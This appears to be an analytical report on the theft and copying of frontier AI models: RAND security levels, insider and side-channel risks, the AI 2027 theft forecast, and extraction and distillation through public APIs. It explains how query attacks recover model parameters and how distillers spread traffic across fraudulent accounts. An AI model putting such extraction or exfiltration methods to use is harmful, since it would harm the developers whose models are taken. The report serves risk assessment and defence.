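SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and regular software updates. At SL2 the company keeps weights only on servers and pays outsiders to test its defences. Neither level deals with insiders. At SL3 staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the company has two independent layers of security, each meant to hold if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 eight, because an attacker with fifty zero-days can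 break through defences that would stop an attacker with two.

SL4 also physically limits how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored. RAND suggests 5% of the weights' size per year, so a thief who used only the permitted connections would need 20 years to copy them all. At SL5 the company keeps the weights, except those in production use, on a network with no outside connection. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. It expected companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

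The levels describe what a company should build, but RAND attaches no probability to "likely thwart" and scored attackers only against an average company. A forecaster who knows that a developer has reached SL3 therefore still has to guess how often an OC4 operation would succeed there.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, meaning software flaws, stolen passwords and badly configured systems. They agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Their views differed widely on physical break-ins, supply chains and human intelligence (spying through people). Side channels and large supplies of zero-days were especially contentious. A side-channel attack infers secrets from a machine's physical behaviour. For example, a computer can use different amounts of electricity to multiply two numbers and to square one, and an eavesdropper who measures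 the difference can work out an encryption key. Many experts thought it infeasible to leak a whole set of weights this way, because the files are so large and the channel is so slow, but a thief may need only the key that decrypts them.

Most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible attacks specific to AI were. Opinions on extracting weights by querying a model ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible", and RAND's scores for it are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3.

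A single score hides this kind of split, which affects forecasts. Suppose half the experts think an attack works 90% of the time and half think it works 10% of the time. At the average of 50%, five independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success. But if one camp is right, the chance is either almost 100% or 41%, depending on which. Giving each camp equal weight makes it about 70%.

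The experts disagreed most about the strongest defences. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop any attacker, while others claimed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A forecaster could therefore put the chance of theft from a well-protected company near 0% or near 100%, depending on which experts they asked.

They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The number matters because each person with access adds to the risk. For example, if each had a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights, the yearly chance of a theft would be about 63% with 1,000 people and 3% with 30. RAND points out that a company can ease the trade-off between security and access by giving people more restricted ways to use the weights.

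### Why such estimates may be too low

Public records are least complete for the most capable attackers. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. Those that do become public often do so years later. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, a group that analysts link to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in updates to widely used software. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them for further intrusion. Nevo estimated that the attackers went undetected for about 14 months, during which a count of known attacks would have missed all of these intrusions.

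RAND's experts could correct for some of this from private knowledge, but outsiders can't check the correction. RAND also assumes that some state methods remain unknown even to its experts.

The full price of a software flaw can also mislead an analyst about which attackers would use it and on which targets. A flaw in the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already owns one pays only the marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of one more attack. Suppose a state spends $2.5 million on a zero-day and each use carries a 2% risk of exposing it. The zero-day will last for 50 uses on average, at $50,000 each, so a $1 million prize would be worth attacking even though it is worth less than the full price. A RAND study from 2017 found that outsiders took a median of five years to discover a zero-day that someone else had already found, so a state can often reuse one for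 a long time.

States can also get flaws without paying market prices. China requires anyone who finds a flaw there to report it to the government, which reportedly uses these flaws in its own attacks. Nevo said in the interview that an OC4 or OC5 attacker can also break into the channels researchers use to report flaws to companies, which gives the attacker a steady stream of new ones.

RAND's estimates can also be too high. Many leading developers may be better protected than the average company in RAND's scores, and scoring the best attacker in each class overstates what the others can do. Underestimation is the greater danger for OC4 and OC5, because these attackers are the most secretive and can reuse what they already own.

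### Stealing ideas instead of weights

A rival may prefer to steal a company's methods for building models rather than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended RAND's framework to these methods, which include designs, training recipes and ways of preparing data. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months because methods improved. At that rate, a rival that steals a year's worth of progress needs about a third as much computing to reach the same performance. But it still needs computers, data and skilled people to use the stolen methods, whereas stolen weights provide a working model at once.

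Weights take up terabytes, but someone can explain a valuable idea in a phone call. Channels too slow for stealing weights are therefore fast enough for stealing ideas. Of the 44 attack vectors in the 2026 report, six are new:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- hidden cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing secrets out of staff in conversation
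- learning them from former employees
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets

Participants named human intelligence as the chief concern. They worried about employees who take bribes and about those who say too much at conferences and parties, which no technical control can prevent. They rated several attack vectors as feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords, former employees and compromised software packages, because these depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

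The 2026 scores aren't comparable with those of 2024, although both run from 1 to 5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts to rate each vector on a binary scale, then combined the answers and converted them to five points. The resulting score mainly reflects how many experts chose each answer. If all 20 thought an attack had a 60% chance of success and called it feasible, it could get the top score, but on the 2024 scale it would get only a 3 or 4. The report also omits the full scores, so outsiders can't check them vector by vector.

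The mix of experts probably influenced the results. Three of the 20 specialised in human intelligence, and only one in AI research. Experts from intelligence mostly considered shielded rooms and soundproofing essential against states, while some from cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the cost.

Experimenters have directly measured the success rate of at least one of the new vectors. In 2016, testers tried, with permission, to read sensitive information from screens and desks at 46 companies. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half took less than 15 minutes. Experiments like this are a better basis for a forecast than opinion, but they are practical only for attacks that are cheap and safe to stage.

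### From a score to a yearly chance

A forecaster who wants the chance of a theft within a year can start from RAND's scores, but has to add a good deal. Take an OC2 attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password, uses it to reach more sensitive systems, and finds a poorly guarded copy of the weights. RAND scores these steps 4, 3 and 2. Multiplying the low ends of the three ranges, and then the high ends, gives the chance that one operation succeeds:

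0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4.8%

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 19.2%

If attackers make five independent attempts on the company in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)^5, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That gives between 22% and 66%. With one attempt the chance is 5% to 19%, and with twenty it is 63% to 99%. The scores alone leave a wide range, and the number of attempts changes the estimate even more.

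The multiplication is questionable because RAND's score for a step already allows for whether the attacker can carry out the steps before it, so it counts some of the difficulty twice. The calculation also covers only one route, and an attacker who fails by email can try bribery. Both simplifications make the result too low. Two others raise it, because the calculation ignores the difficulty of moving terabytes of data out unnoticed and assumes the victim is an ordinary company.

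The number of attempts is the largest missing input. RAND's figure of more than 100 OC4 operations a year is a state's capacity for all its targets, from foreign ministries to power grids, and RAND doesn't estimate what share would go to AI companies. If each OC4 operation had a 5% chance of stealing a well-defended developer's weights, ten attempts in a year would raise the chance of a theft to about 40%. To choose between one attempt and ten, a forecaster has to judge how much the state wants the model and what else it could do with the same people, and RAND's scores don't measure either.

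RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and it gives no dates for when that will change. It marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly: the five specific to AI, social engineering, and password cracking. It did not mark weaknesses in encryption, although AI companies have since reported some. The 2026 extension is also out of date, though less so, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published it on 20 July 2026, fourteen months after their workshop.

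RAND also did not rate individual companies, so a forecaster needs a separate assessment of each developer's security, such as the December 2026 ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI 2027 scenario tried to fill several of these gaps by naming a thief, a victim and a date.

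## The AI 2027 forecast that China would steal a frontier model

In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. In the scenario, China steals the most advanced US model in early 2027. The estimates behind the theft come from a supplement, *Security Forecast* by Romeo Dean (2025), which estimates when AI developers will reach RAND's levels of protection.

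### A timetable for RAND's levels

RAND's level 3 means that a company can "likely thwart" criminal gangs and insiders (OC3). Dean instead requires a 95% chance of repelling an OC3 attempt to steal the weights of the company's leading model in under two months, and defines the other levels the same way. The 95% makes Dean's standard stricter than RAND's, but the two-month limit makes it looser, because a company can meet the standard and still lose its weights to a thief who takes a year.

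Even a 95% chance of repelling each attempt is weak protection against a persistent state. If a state makes an attempt every two months and each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.95^6, or 26%. But falling short of a level doesn't make theft likely, because a company below Dean's level 4 could repel 90% of OC4 attempts or none.

Dean gives separate levels for a model's weights and for its "algorithmic secrets", the methods behind the model. The fractions show progress towards the next level.

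| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US company, weights | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Leading Chinese company, weights | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Leading US company, secrets | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5 |
| US staff with access to key secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of those, spies or people under coercion | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

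Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 at the end of 2024, mainly because about 1,000 employees could work with the weights, and thought Google might be at level 3. These low ratings fit an earlier finding by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies. In June, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone had talked to insiders at the leading developers and found some of the companies badly protected against espionage.

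Dean expected US companies to stay at level 2 until 2026. To reach level 3, they would have to restrict the fast internet connections out of their data centres, and they would have little reason to until their models could noticeably speed up AI research. China would start merging its AI companies into a national project in mid-2026 and protect it against American sabotage. After the theft in early 2027, the US government would find out within a month and help the leading company improve its security. Getting from level 3 to level 5 would take about a year.

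### What the security professionals thought

Dean relied partly on polls from two AI security workshops. At the first, in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 of the 30 participants answered.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal a leading US model's weights before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No company will reach level 5 unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the US government helps | 17 | 5 | 5 |
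| If AI security became the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion, a leading developer could reach level 5 in under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The 21 participants who agreed with the statement about theft are 78% of the total. That is the share who agreed, not the probability of theft, because a participant who put the chance at 55% and one who put it at 95% would both have agreed. The statement also doesn't mention China, and its deadline is almost three years after the theft in the scenario.

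Suppose the group did think there was a 78% chance of a theft between 2025 and 2029, with the risk constant over the five years. The chance would then be 26% in any year, if no theft had happened before it. The chance of a theft by the end of 2026 would be 45%, and the chance that the first theft came in the first three months of 2027 would be about 4%. A scenario has to choose a date, but even someone who agrees with the story should give that date a low probability.

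In the second workshop, held online in January 2025, ten participants gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would take less than a month to discover a 2027 theft by a state. They put the chance that a computing cluster as large as Stargate, a giant American data-centre project, would reach level 5 before 2028 at 41.5%. Dean raised both probabilities to fit a scenario with faster AI progress and more government involvement. The resulting dates are therefore forecasts of what would happen if the rest of AI 2027 came true. The participants may also have been more worried than other security professionals, since they had chosen to attend workshops on the subject.

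### How fast the data has to move

A deadline turns the size of a file into a speed. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so a thief who wants to move 2 terabytes (TB) in a month needs an average of

2,000,000 MB ÷ 2,600,000 seconds ≈ 0.77 MB per second

This is about the speed of one high-definition video stream, and a data centre with millions of customers sends out far more. Dean expected the leading model to grow to 10 TB by April 2027. Stealing a model that size in two months would take 1.9 MB per second, which is still easy to hide in ordinary traffic.

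RAND suggests limiting outgoing data to 5% of the weights' size per year, which would make the theft much harder. For a 10 TB model, that limit allows about 16 KB per second, and the thief needs 120 times that. Dean's figures slightly understate the speed needed in some years. For December 2026, the figures are an 8 TB model and a rate of 2.5 TB a month, at which the theft would take more than three months and miss the deadline.

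Dean counts secrets as stolen if more than 1 KB leaks out of the most important 10 KB of the past month's ideas, and 1 KB is less than 200 words. Dean writes that stealing secrets takes around a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, comparing 1 KB with 2 TB a month. The actual ratio is

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000 bytes = 2,000,000,000

or two billion. The correction strengthens Dean's point that secrets are harder to protect than weights. Even under RAND's limit, 1 KB could leave in less than a tenth of a second. Dean thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important insights in 2025. Hackers have obtained such information before. In 2023 one reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and got private details of its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

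### How many insiders a state needs

If each trusted employee has the same independent chance of being a spy or acting under coercion, the formula for repeated attempts also gives the chance that a company has at least one compromised insider. Dean started with a rate of 0.5%, roughly the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project, and raised it to 1% for 2026.

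| Trusted employees | Chance of at least one at 0.5% | Chance of at least one at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 300 | 78% | 95% |
| 2,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If each trusted employee has a 1% chance of being a spy, cutting their number from 2,000 to 200 reduces the expected number of spies from 20 to two. But the company still has an 87% chance of having at least one, which may be enough to steal secrets. In Dean's timetable, the US company gets rid of its last spy by the end of 2027, when it has 100 trusted employees. The chance that none of those 100 is a spy is 61% at a rate of 0.5%, and 37% at 1%.

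Participants in the January workshop were a little more optimistic. They gave a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers, chosen to avoid this problem, would have at least one foreign spy or coerced person, which works out to about 0.36% per person. For a Chinese project they said 32%, or about 0.19% per person.

These rates are uncertain in both directions. The Manhattan Project's rate includes only spies who were eventually identified, so the true rate may have been higher. But spies may come in clusters, because one can recruit a colleague or a single failure of vetting can let in several. For the same average number of spies, clustering lowers the chance of having any.

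The calculation also applies better to secrets than to weights. A researcher who knows the month's best ideas may have no way to copy several terabytes of weights. People at the companies that run the developer's data centres may be able to, but a count of the developer's own trusted staff leaves them out. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, whose title refers to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that Amazon and Google could extract the weights of Anthropic's Claude models without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business.

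### The forecast against events

The theft is forecast for early 2027, so it can't be checked yet, but the security levels can. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL-3), according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

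Dean's figure for December 2026 was 3.3, so the forecast was close and, if anything, slightly too optimistic. The comparison is rough because the reviews used RAND's scale, which doesn't include Dean's 95% or two-month deadline. Reuters could not verify the report, and Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems. Outside reviewers can miss both defences and weaknesses that a company keeps secret.

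Anthropic's account of its security is consistent with the rating. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its current protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers with chains of new zero-days. Anthropic says no leading developer can stop such attackers. RAND's OC3 includes insiders, so a company that excludes the most sophisticated of them would have trouble claiming all of level 3. Anthropic lists ten controls, including bandwidth limits and a rule that two people must approve access to weights, but it redacted its caveats about six of them, so outsiders can't tell how well they work.

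Companies have also done more to counter spies than Dean's forecast might suggest. Dean thought US developers were unlikely to tighten office and staff security enough by the end of 2026 to stop small leaks to an OC3 attacker. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". In August 2025 OpenAI made an FBI veteran its head of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve watching its own staff. These measures show that the companies take the threat seriously, but not whether they could stop someone from leaking 200 words.

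There is also some evidence of attempts. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", though some of these applicants may have wanted a salary rather than secrets. Rao (2026) reported in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that people in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026, but breaking into a product falls far short of copying its model's weights.

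### What silence about thefts can show

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a leading US developer's model weights. The Financial Times's sources discussed what might happen if someone stole a model, and as of July, MITRE's catalogue recorded full access to a model's parameters only in exercises.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because a victim may not know its model was stolen. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had obtained a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The contractors had been able to use that model for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic says nobody took any weights. A victim that does know of a theft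 may keep quiet, and a government may classify what it finds. If Chinese models suddenly improved, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the cause was theft, distillation or good research.

A rough calculation shows how little silence should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has already stolen a leading model. Take the workshop's 47% as the chance that someone detects a theft, and assume an even chance that a detected theft becomes public. Then 77% of thefts stay hidden. After hearing of no theft, the forecaster should lower the 30% to

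0.30 × 0.77 ÷ (0.30 × 0.77 + 0.70) ≈ 25%

The workshop's figure covers only the first month after a theft. A lack of public reports is somewhat stronger evidence against an older theft, because investigators and journalists would have had longer to discover it.

The lack of a public announcement through the spring of 2027 wouldn't refute Dean's forecast either. Dean expects the US government to discover the theft within a month, but the government could keep it secret. If the government led an abrupt tightening of security at one company, that would be stronger evidence for a theft than the lack of an announcement would be against one.

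### Whether a state would want the weights

Researchers at Harvard and Berkeley have catalogued more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and theft of intellectual property from American victims between 1995 and 2024, or about ten a year. But AI weights may be a less attractive target than a design that takes many years to develop. Dean estimates that China is about six months behind. If stealing a model takes two months and getting it to run well takes another month, China gains only three months. It also needs enough computers to run the model, and distillation offers many of the same abilities at a lower cost. CyberScoop reported that, according to Anthropic, seven Chinese developers have used distillation against Claude since February 2026.

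The main reply is that a few months could matter much more if AI is speeding up AI research. In Dean's timetable, by April 2027 the leading US company does research five times as fast as it would without AI. At that speed it does 30 months of ordinary research in six months, so a rival six months behind has a great deal to gain from a theft. Dean puts China's research at 1.5 times normal speed in December 2026 and four times normal speed in April 2027, after the theft. How much a state wants the weights therefore depends on whether models accelerate research this much, which is a separate and disputed forecast.

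Distillation also doesn't work on a model that outsiders can't query. Anthropic uses a model internally, known only as Model 2, that it doesn't plan to release. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the most capable model Anthropic offered to outsiders at the time, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that its theft would be "extremely bad". A rival that wants such a model's abilities has to steal the weights or the secrets, or do the research itself. Anthropic also argues in its August report that stealing weights becomes more attractive by comparison as developers check customers more carefully and make distillation harder.

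A state may also want the weights for reasons other than catching up. Faisal points out that an adversary with the AI companies' secret findings about cryptography could in theory read large amounts of Western data. A spy agency could try to steal those findings, or the model that found them if that model could find them again.

A thief also has to consider what it might lose. A state that already reads a developer's internal messages could lose that access if it were caught moving terabytes of weights. That is a reason to take secrets quietly, or to save the theft for a model worth the risk. In Dean's timetable the theft does set off a lockdown, although the workshop participants thought a fast one unlikely. They gave a 32.8% chance that the US government, if it found out that China had stolen a model with strong hacking skills, would urgently raise security to level 5 within six months.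 Combined with the 46.9% chance of discovery within a month, this gives

0.469 × 0.328 ≈ 15%

The prospect of a fast move to level 5 wouldn't much deter a state that shared these estimates. The state could still lose some of its sources in a slower or partial lockdown.

### Whether anyone can stop a top-priority operation

In Dean's timetable, US weights reach level 5 after about a year of work, which means they are protected even against the most capable states' top-priority operations. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. Dean can assume a faster pace partly because AI in the scenario becomes superhuman at computer security and helps with the defence. If AI improves more slowly, level 5 takes longer to reach, but the models are also less valuable to steal.

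Sceptics object that a company can't isolate a model it sells, because it has to keep copies of the weights in many data centres connected to the internet. Disconnecting them would end most of its business. One reply is that a company needs to isolate only its most dangerous research models, which have no outside customers. But some sceptics think that building isolated facilities on the necessary scale would interrupt training for months or years. Rosen recommends isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these steps could slow the development of models. A company that takes them could fall behind competitors that don't. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, wants the government to require companies to do more, and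 most of the Berkeley participants doubted that any company would reach level 5 without strong outside pressure and help.

RAND's scores imply that a top-priority state operation would probably get into even an isolated network at an average technology company. Isolation also doesn't remove the risk from insiders, since some people have to work with the model.

Still, a defence can be useful even if a determined state eventually steals a model. Suppose a developer replaces its best model every six months. A state that needs two months to steal the weights gets the current model or the one before it. If better security makes the theft take a year, the state gets a model that is two generations old.

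## Copying models through their public interfaces

A rival can also copy a model without breaking in, by querying it as a customer. Distillation copies only the model's abilities, while extraction recovers its weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes two standards for judging a copy. A copy has high fidelity if its output nearly matches the original's on every input, and high accuracy if it performs as well as the original on a chosen kind of task. Distillation aims only at accuracy, which is easier to achieve.

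### Recovering the parameters

Researchers first extracted very simple models. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked models that they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, two companies that sold predictions by the query. (An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends queries.) One type of target was a logistic regression, which multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds a constant β and converts the sum into a probability p:

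log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + β

The attacker chooses the inputs and the service returns p, so each query gives one linear equation, and d + 1 queries are usually enough to find the model's d + 1 unknown parameters. Tramèr and colleagues copied one logistic regression on Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree on BigML with 4,013 queries. BigML charged between $0.10 and $5 per thousand queries, so copying the tree would have cost an attacker $0.40 to $20. Tramèr and colleagues warned that no company could recover its training costs by charging for queries if copying the model cost less than using it.

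Large language models are much harder to extract, but Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of several models. This layer turns an internal list of h numbers into a much longer list of scores, one for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The scores can vary in only h independent ways, so once an attacker has collected more than h lists of scores, each new list is a combination of the earlier ones. The attacker can use this to find h, and can work out the layer from the lists, apart from a choice of coordinates.

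Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of OpenAI's small models ada and babbage for less than $20. They estimated that doing the same for gpt-3.5-turbo, then in wide use, would cost under $2,000. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, it has 32,000 × 4,096 parameters, or about 131 million, which is 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, it is 0.4%. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) reports that nobody has extended the attack to a second layer, and attributes this to limits on what a model's outputs reveal rather than to an oversight by researchers.

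Distillation avoids this obstacle because the copier doesn't need to know anything about the original's parameters. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports spending under $300 to distill commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare.

### From experiments to campaigns

A developer that distils a language model can use it to write example answers, clean training data or grade the new model's work. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, uses the term "adversarial" only for large-scale copying through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction.

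Signs of such copying appeared in 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gave the first detailed counts in February 2026. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, but it said three Chinese developers had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, according to a report carried by Euronext.

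| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million |

Alibaba's campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026 and used almost 25,000 accounts. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges per day, no more than a busy ordinary customer might have. Anthropic says it recognises campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as many similar prompts aimed at one ability. The distillers also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

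On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on the copying of American models through distillation by Chinese developers, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies had used the American developers' own APIs, cloud providers, services that pool access to many models, and grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations", and had bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among staff. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

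Some of these claims are better supported than others. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies gave no direct evidence that the Chinese government knew about the copying. The agencies also wrote that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The counts of exchanges come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, although it says it traced some accounts to particular researchers.

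### Theft or ordinary practice

The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. In July, China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and called the practice widespread in both countries, according to a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that the ministry rejected the September allegations as unfounded and threatened to retaliate against any measures that followed. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance but did not address the allegations against each company, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as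 unfounded accusations and smears*.

Many American companies also object to treating distillation as theft. In July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and dozens of others signed an open letter warning policymakers not to confuse a widely used technique with misappropriation (Microsoft, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic had not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). In February, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, so a company can defend the technique in general and still object to a particular rival's use of it.

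Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that distillers mostly receive the same kind of output as any other customer, which makes it hard to claim that they took copyrighted material or trade secrets. On this view, using false identities to get around a ban is the conduct most likely to be illegal, because breaking a company's terms of service generally doesn't violate US computer-crime law. Sokhansanj also quotes Elon Musk, who admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

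### What a campaign costs

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange to estimate the size of these campaigns. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges total 130 billion to 325 billion tokens. By comparison, CNAS cites an estimate that all the example answers DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model totaled 6.4 billion tokens.

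Fortune (2026) gives prices per million output tokens for four models, which allow a rough estimate of what a campaign of MiniMax's size would cost in mid-2026:

| Model copied | Price per million tokens | Cost of 130–325 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | $50 | $6.5 million to $16.3 million |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | $15 | $2.0 million to $4.9 million |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | $4.40 | $0.6 million to $1.4 million |
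| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 | $0.1 million to $0.3 million |

MiniMax probably paid less than the figure in the top row, because its campaign predates Fable 5, the calculation charges every token at the output price, and resellers undercut official prices. Resellers can do so even though developers keep closing their accounts. CNAS found that one reseller lists the cost of bans among its ordinary operating expenses. The lower rows show how much cheaper it is to copy a model that is itself a copy. Once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model and released the result, others can learn from the released model without contacting the American company.

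The savings from a campaign are harder to estimate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A competitor that learns from the finished model can skip some of that work but still has to pay for its own final training run.

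MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for model development in the year to September 2025, including about $32 million on final training runs. A copying campaign costing $6.5 million to $16.3 million would pay for itself if it saved 5% to 12% of that $141 million. If a company would otherwise have to spend as much as OpenAI, even a $16.3 million campaign would pay for itself by saving a third of one percent of that spending.

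CNAS argues that the companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't worth the money. That is probably right, but at these prices the benefit doesn't have to be large. A company willing to spend $10 million on distillation expects to gain more than that, but distillation may not be the core of its strategy.

The agencies also dispute the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model, because the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. It covers only the final run, so it understates the cost of developing V3. But the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic counted would have cost less than $190,000 even at Fable 5's price. Distilled data would add much to the total only if DeepSeek collected far more from other models, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing.

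Prices can also fall suddenly when someone finds a better method, as they did for SHA-1. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that researchers had found a flaw at OpenAI that could have made distillation cheaper.

### What distillation leaves out

A distiller has only a set of example answers and still needs a base model, computers and a skilled team, which are expensive. MiniMax spent its $141 million, and Z.AI $216 million over a slightly earlier year, during the period in which the agencies say Chinese companies were distilling. Someone with stolen weights could have skipped most of that spending. MiniMax put 23% of its spending into final training runs, compared with 10% at OpenAI, as one would expect if copying reduced the need for experiments. But Z.AI's share was only 12%, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle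 the matter.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on hard problems and gets rewards for solving them, accounts for a growing share of performance. Lambert points out that the model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them is most of the cost. Answers from another model can give it a good start but can't replace this practice, and they can even make the model worse. Lambert adds in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that distilled data gives a model a useful start but isn't the main driver of Chinese progress.

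The results so far fit this more modest view. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Moonshot admitted to a "noticeable gap" in user experience between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. The agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of Fable 5 data, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3 much.

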